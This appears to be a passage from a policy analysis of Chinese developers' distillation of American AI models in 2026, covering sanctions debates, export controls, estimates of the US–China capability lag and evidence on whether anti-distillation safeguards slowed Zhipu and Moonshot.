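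A provider's logs don't help either when the model being distilled is open-weight. Anthropic could count Alibaba's requests because they came to its own servers. A company that downloads DeepSeek-R1 and runs it on its own machines can produce a million reasoning traces, and no one else will have a record of them. The Pentagon could demand a supplier's training records or a signed statement, but it would then depend on the supplier's honesty and record-keeping.

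Outsiders learned the origin of Anysphere's Composer 2 by accident. The company launched the model in March 2026 with a technical report on its training. Developers then noticed an internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl", in the API's responses, and a co-founder confirmed the link to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Fudan University.

The word "substantially" is also hard to apply. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. By that measure Composer 2 is mostly American, but all of its weights started out as Moonshot's. In distillation, by contrast, a thousand R1 traces of 10,000 tokens each total 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek-V3 was trained. Yet the s1 experiment suggests that a thousand good traces can greatly improve a model's reasoning. A threshold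 based on the amount of data would miss this effect, and one based on the effect itself would need a comparison model that nobody has trained.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department had meanwhile turned against Anthropic, an American provider, over terms it considered too strict. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a term meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. It pressured the company by threatening its business with the military and military contractors. The government wanted more access for itself in this dispute, whereas in most of the others in 2026 it wanted Anthropic to serve fewer people or approved of it doing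 so.

### China's position and its draft controls

Chinese academics, like the Commerce Ministry, have accused the United States of a double standard. Fudan University pointed out that American researchers had built Alpaca from the output of OpenAI's models without anyone calling it theft. It also cited Cursor's Composer 2 as proof that American companies distill Chinese models. That example doesn't fit, because Cursor fine-tuned weights that Moonshot had published for others to use, and didn't need false accounts to get them.

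Chinese researchers have openly described some of their use of American models. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan how a team of AI agents should divide up programming problems, then training a smaller model on the plans. AsiaOne found both cases in the Reuters review of Chinese documents. People who thought they were stealing would be unlikely to publish their methods, but publication doesn't show whether they had OpenAI's permission.

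Beijing also promotes distillation as industrial policy. In January, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. The plan doesn't tell companies to distill American models, and it makes sense without them. For example, a factory could distill a small model for inspecting welds from Qwen, a Chinese model. But the policy does make Beijing less likely to accept an agreement restricting distillation in general.

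On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's October article *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. It also exempts technology that developers have already made public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the ministry adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

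The API exemption resembles the one in the AI Diffusion rule of 2025. Both governments were more concerned about a model leaving the country than about foreigners using it remotely. Under the Chinese draft, export law would still allow an American company to query a restricted Chinese model and train on its answers. The draft also exempts published technology, so it does little about models Chinese companies have already published. It might matter more for future models, if Beijing decides that some are too valuable to release.

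Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this appeared in no written statement. None of these points deals with distillation or chips. The two governments could raise those subjects in the regular AI dialogue that Washington announced, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, after a summit in September.

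### Whether to punish first or measure first

IAPS argued in its memo that the companies cannot solve the problem alone. A distiller loses very little from a ban compared with the value of the answers, so detection without penalties is unlikely to change anyone's behavior. Resellers earn more when they sell more access, and no single provider can put them out of business. IAPS also cited an analysis of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals, which found that the armed forces were seeking AI, including DeepSeek's models, for their operations.

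Besides Entity List additions, IAPS wanted the government to consider sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law is tougher than H.R. 8283. Once the president identifies a foreign company that knowingly took part in or benefited from significant trade-secret theft that threatens national security or the economy, the government must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions. The law also covers anyone who significantly supported the theft, which could include resellers. The government first used it in February 2026. For the law to apply, distillation would have to count as trade-secret theft, which IAPS acknowledged would be a novel interpretation.

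Sokhansanj opposed stretching the law in this way. If the government treated a model's answers as a trade secret to sanction DeepSeek, AI companies could use the same reasoning in private lawsuits against American competitors and open-source developers. Sokhansanj also thought letting AI companies forbid others to learn from their models would concentrate the industry further. Sokhansanj favored acting against fraudulent accounts and evasion of bans, and considered sanctions more useful for punishing distillers than for stopping them.

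New evidence has weakened two points Sokhansanj made in July. The first was that distillation might not matter much, because DeepSeek had become a leading developer with only 150,000 exchanges by Anthropic's count. In September, Anthropic counted 12.1 million in two weeks. The second was that nobody had shown that distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, which Sokhansanj agreed would change the trade-secret analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since described campaigns to extract it. The objection to treating ordinary answers as property doesn't depend on either point.

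Toner was concerned that a campaign against distillation might crowd out work on other security threats. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company developed its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips. In April, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner recommended measures, such as sharing threat intelligence, that also help against other kinds of misuse, and warned that some defenses against distillation could make American companies less competitive.

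All three supported more information sharing. They differed mainly over whether the government should impose penalties before it knows how much distillation contributes. IAPS acknowledged that experts disagree about this, but thought the potential harm justified acting as a precaution. Sokhansanj wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to study the question first. It could test whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether someone could get the same benefit from existing open-weight models.

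H.R. 8283 would require some of that work, since its assessment must cover the economic and security consequences of successful attacks. Just Security, which supports sanctions, also considered it especially important to learn how much each Chinese developer relies on distillation, because the public record doesn't show it. But the State and Commerce departments would lead the bill's assessment rather than a technical body, and much of their evidence would have to come from the companies that had asked for action.

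## By late 2026: how much copying and its prevention have mattered

Congress drafted sanctions, and OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt parts of their APIs, but by December 2026 there was still no public estimate of how much distillation had helped the developers who used it that outsiders could check. Distillation has very probably helped Chinese developers keep up with American ones, but the published figures for how much come from people with a stake in the answer. Anonymous insiders have described early signs that the companies' new defenses slowed two Chinese developers that autumn, but those signs appeared just as Washington restricted the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

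### How far behind Chinese models have been

Analysts usually measure the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day $t$, it takes the best Chinese score so far, $C(t)$, and finds the last day $s$ on which the best American score, $U(s)$, was no more than one point higher. The lag is then

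$$L(t) = t - \max\{\, s \le t : U(s) \le C(t) + 1 \,\}.$$

Between 2023 and late 2025, the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for the first five months of 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The American government's own estimate came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that V4 was the most capable Chinese model the center had tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged Moonshot's July model in *On Kimi K3*. Anthropic's Tarun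 Chhabra gave a figure at the Aspen Security Forum on July 15, the day before K3 came out.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | April 2026 | About 8 |
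| Chhabra | Average across models | July 2026 | 6 to 9 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the best closed models | July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 |

Some people thought K3 had closed the gap almost completely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by Arena, an AI evaluator. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cited a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But Moonshot chose those benchmarks. Mowshowitz added that K3 ran at maximum effort on all of them, usually using many more tokens than Fable or Sol did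 in similar tests, and thought it was probably less impressive in practice.

Small changes in method can move these estimates by several months. In Epoch AI's earlier data, the best Chinese model on December 1, 2025 was more than a point below o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag was seven and a half months. In the group's later data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released that same day, has a higher score than before, within a point of o3's. With the later scores, the same formula gives a lag of four or five months.

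Measuring the gap in months also obscures how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that closed models led open-weight ones by an average of 8 points on its index in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement. The same gap can therefore be four, six or eight months, depending on how it is measured. It may also be larger than the index shows, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies keep some of their best models unreleased.

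### Anthropic's estimate of distillation's share

Chhabra said the United States could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled its models, according to Seth. Chhabra's estimate of the actual lead was six to nine months, so at either end of the range distillation would have removed half of it:

$$\frac{12-6}{12} = \frac{18-9}{18} = 50\%.$$

Chhabra does not seem to have explained how Anthropic worked out what would have happened without distillation. Anthropic can count requests and study how training on its models' answers affects a student model, but it can't see what else goes into training Kimi or Qwen. Anthropic was also lobbying for tighter export controls at the time.

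A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reported. Both views could be true. If, for example, distillation accounted for 40% of the narrowing and four other factors for 15% each, distillation would be the largest cause but explain less than half.

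Wildeford and Bearman, who favor sanctions, called the size of distillation's effect "unclear and disputed". They said that adding another model's output to one's own training data is a hard research problem, because the new data can interact unpredictably with the rest and doesn't always improve the result. They also worried that distillation makes Chinese developers look more self-sufficient than they are, and compared this with the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials overestimated Soviet missile production and planned badly as a result. Sokhansanj asked whether distillation does much for models near the frontier, or mainly benefits smaller ones and helps developers check their work.

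The record of the gap doesn't show how much distillation has mattered. The 14-month lag of May 2024 falls within Chhabra's range for a world without distillation, so distillation could account for the narrowing since then. But Chinese developers could already train on OpenAI's answers in 2023 and early 2024, before the company blocked them. Their own base models also improved greatly after that, and DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning without a teacher model. The gap didn't shrink as the reported copying grew, either. Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of three months behind between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026, around the time Anthropic was counting millions of exchanges. Distillation might still have kept the gap from growing further.

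### What Kimi K3 can tell us

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers to improve K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been on general sale for only about 18 days when K3 came out on July 16. A developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model in that time, but Fable can't have contributed much to the earlier training, which takes far longer. Moonshot could have used older Claude models throughout training.

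K3 also had advantages unrelated to copying. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to scaling01. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3's development. If Moonshot had more computing power and collected more of Claude's answers in the same months, no one can tell from K3's scores which helped more.

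Mowshowitz considered K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it was closer to the American models in post-training (which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) than in pretraining. Distillation would produce this pattern, because copiers mostly use the original model's answers in post-training. But a shortage of chips would too, if pretraining took most of the computing.

K3's results on hacking tests offer another clue. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute tested the model in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best recent models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores:

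| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 flaws | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker on these tests than on general ones. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about attacking computers, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but very few of hacking. The institutes tested the American models with such filters off, so their results reflected skills that customers, and therefore distillers, could rarely access.

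The explanation is plausible, but there are others. Moonshot may have put less work into hacking skills, or lacked the computing power for long reinforcement learning on them. K3's general scores may also overstate its ability, as Mowshowitz thought. And blocking attack questions does not block everything useful for learning to attack. OpenAI's experiment found that a student model trained on traces of defensive work became better at exploiting flaws.

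This test covers only one Chinese model, K3, and one blocked skill, hacking. A stronger version would cover many skills and several Chinese models, recording for each skill how freely American models answered questions about it and how far behind the Chinese models were. If the lag were consistently longer for blocked skills, even among skills that need similar amounts of computing, distillation would be a much more convincing explanation.

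### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

The broadest evidence of how Chinese developers use American models is a Reuters review that AsiaOne published on November 17. Reporters examined more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. They found that researchers used American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, companies built software to collect the output automatically, and specialist workers prepared it for training smaller Chinese models. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry.

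The named examples include the projects at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and Meituan that used OpenAI's models. Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, as described in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. It found that researchers linked to the Chinese military used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small systems they could run on their own computers. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analyzed more than 60 of the papers, told Reuters that the researchers wanted the reasoning behind the answers, which is much harder to teach a model than the answers.

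These reviews show that distillation of American models is common in China and that many people there discuss it openly, but not how much it narrowed the gap. The reporters were looking for cases of distillation, so their count doesn't show what share of Chinese AI projects depend on it. In addition, the named civilian projects trained smaller models for particular jobs, while the gap concerns the largest general models. Companies have little reason to publish the full details of how they trained their flagship models.

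Even a paper that reported a large improvement would not show what the team could have achieved with another source of data. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation can help a developer follow others, but a teacher model must already have a skill before anyone can copy it.

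### An experiment on distillation's share

A direct test would start with three copies of one large base model, similar in size to those that Chinese developers train. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on Claude's reasoning traces and another on the same number of traces from an open-weight model. They would give the third no traces and use the money saved to give it extra reinforcement learning. All three would then go through the same final training and take private tests that nobody had tuned them for.

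The copy trained on open-weight traces matters because a developer who can't get Claude's answers will train on the next best traces instead. If that copy scored almost as well as the one trained on Claude's traces, keeping Claude's answers from competitors would achieve little, even if distillation in general was very useful.

Researchers could then turn the difference in scores into months. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 eight and a half months later, so

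$$\text{months gained} = \frac{\text{difference in score}}{8.2 / 8.5} \approx \frac{\text{difference in score}}{0.96}.$$

At that pace, if distillation cut the US lead by six to nine months, as Chhabra claims, it raised the best Chinese models' scores by roughly 6 to 9 points. Chhabra's estimate would look far too high if the experiment found a gain of only 2 points. A gain of 8 would support it, provided that Chinese developers had collected as much data as the experiment used.

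A single round of training would miss any gains that build up over time. A developer can use a better model to write code and training data for its next one, which is partly why Wildeford and Bearman consider distillation a growing problem. The experiment would also need a very large student model, since a small one might gain much more from a strong teacher than a model already close to the teacher's level. OpenAI and Anthropic have the traces and computers to run the experiment, and CAISI could supervise them so that no one had to take the companies' word for the result. The comparisons they have published so far are narrower, testing full traces against summaries.

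### Late models at Zhipu and Moonshot

The first specific evidence on whether the restrictions worked came from Reuters on November 26, in a story carried by The Business Times. Two people familiar with the matter said that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new American chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

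A person familiar with Moonshot said that defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Google's and Meta's latest releases had made their models attractive substitutes. Anthropic had warned about this kind of switch in October. The switch suggests that the defenses were working, but also that their effect on Moonshot could be small or short-lived if the substitutes are nearly as good.

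Moonshot also expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it lost all its overseas computing. That forecast concerns access to chips, and it is a worst case because the November rule still allows overseas computing under license.

In November 2026 it was also too early to tell whether Moonshot's next model would be late. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027, while a 12-month interval would move it to mid-2027.

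All these details come from unnamed people, and the explanation for each company's delay comes from one person. Zhipu and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. An insider might prefer to blame Washington or OpenAI for a delay caused by poor planning or a failed training run. But saying that safeguards against distillation slowed the work amounts to admitting that the company depended on distillation, which neither company has much reason to reveal.

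On November 23, Zhipu also released a new model, GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, customers lost less from GLM-5.5's delay than its missed date suggests. Such results would also support the insiders who credited model design for China's progress.

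### Separating the chips from the safeguards

Zhipu had planned GLM-5.5 for November, and the chip rule took effect only on November 19, so the rule probably didn't cause most of the delay from November to the end of the year. The safeguards and the ordinary problems of training a very large model are more likely causes. Any further delay into 2027 would have more to do with chips. The best evidence for the safeguards' effect is therefore a delay of about a month, which one person attributed to them in part.

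Other companies' troubles suggest that chip restrictions alone can slow development. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quoted an analyst at Counterpoint Research who blamed American chip restrictions. Tencent is a useful comparison because it was not among the seven companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in September, though it may be distilling anyway.

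Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and the answers of American models. He wrote that Washington and the AI companies moved to block all three in the same month. The companies had started trying to block the use of their models' answers in August, but the measures overlap enough that their effects are hard to separate.

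The measures also reinforce each other. A developer that can't get traces from a teacher model can replace some of them with more reinforcement learning, but that takes chips, and a developer short of chips can reduce the computing it needs by training on traces. Suppose a model takes six months to develop with both traces and overseas chips, eight without the traces, nine without the overseas chips and 14 without either. Losing only the traces adds two months and losing only the chips adds three, but losing both adds eight. There is no single correct way to divide the other three months between the two causes.

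Some analysts expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. That would be a clear increase from the four months Epoch AI measured in early 2026, but close to CAISI's April estimate of eight months and the top of Chhabra's range. Showing that the restrictions widened the gap will require using the same measure before and after them.

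### Comparing release schedules

Researchers could also compare companies that relied on distillation with those that did not. Let $I$ be the average time between a group's releases. The effect of a new defense would be

$$\left(I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{distillers}} - \left(I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{others}}.$$

If distillers' intervals grew by three months and the others' by two, the estimate would be one month. Subtracting the others' increase removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shortage of chips, but it would not remove the extra effect of a chip rule that affected distillers more.

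Timing could help with that, but the gap between the two measures is too short to judge release schedules. Anthropic began enforcing its new checks on accounts created from August 31, 80 days before the chip rule took effect. In Epoch AI's data, Zhipu's releases from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1 came between 51 and 83 days apart, so a one-month delay in one model would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

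The companies also differ in how exposed they are to the chip rule. Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models, and it has been looking for more in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. Constantin reported that Zhipu has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot slowed sharply in 2027 and Zhipu did not, the rule would be the more likely cause. If both slowed by similar amounts, the safeguards would be a more likely cause than they would otherwise be. The rule could also slow Zhipu, though, which evidently still needs some foreign computing, since a Zhipu insider expected the rule to delay GLM-5.5.

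Release dates are a crude measure, because a company can keep to its schedule by releasing a weaker model, or fall behind while it improves a stronger one. Researchers would do better to test each new model on the same private problems, track the scores over time, and record what each model cost to train. Reuters described low cost as a key advantage of Chinese developers, and the restrictions could reduce that advantage without changing any release date.
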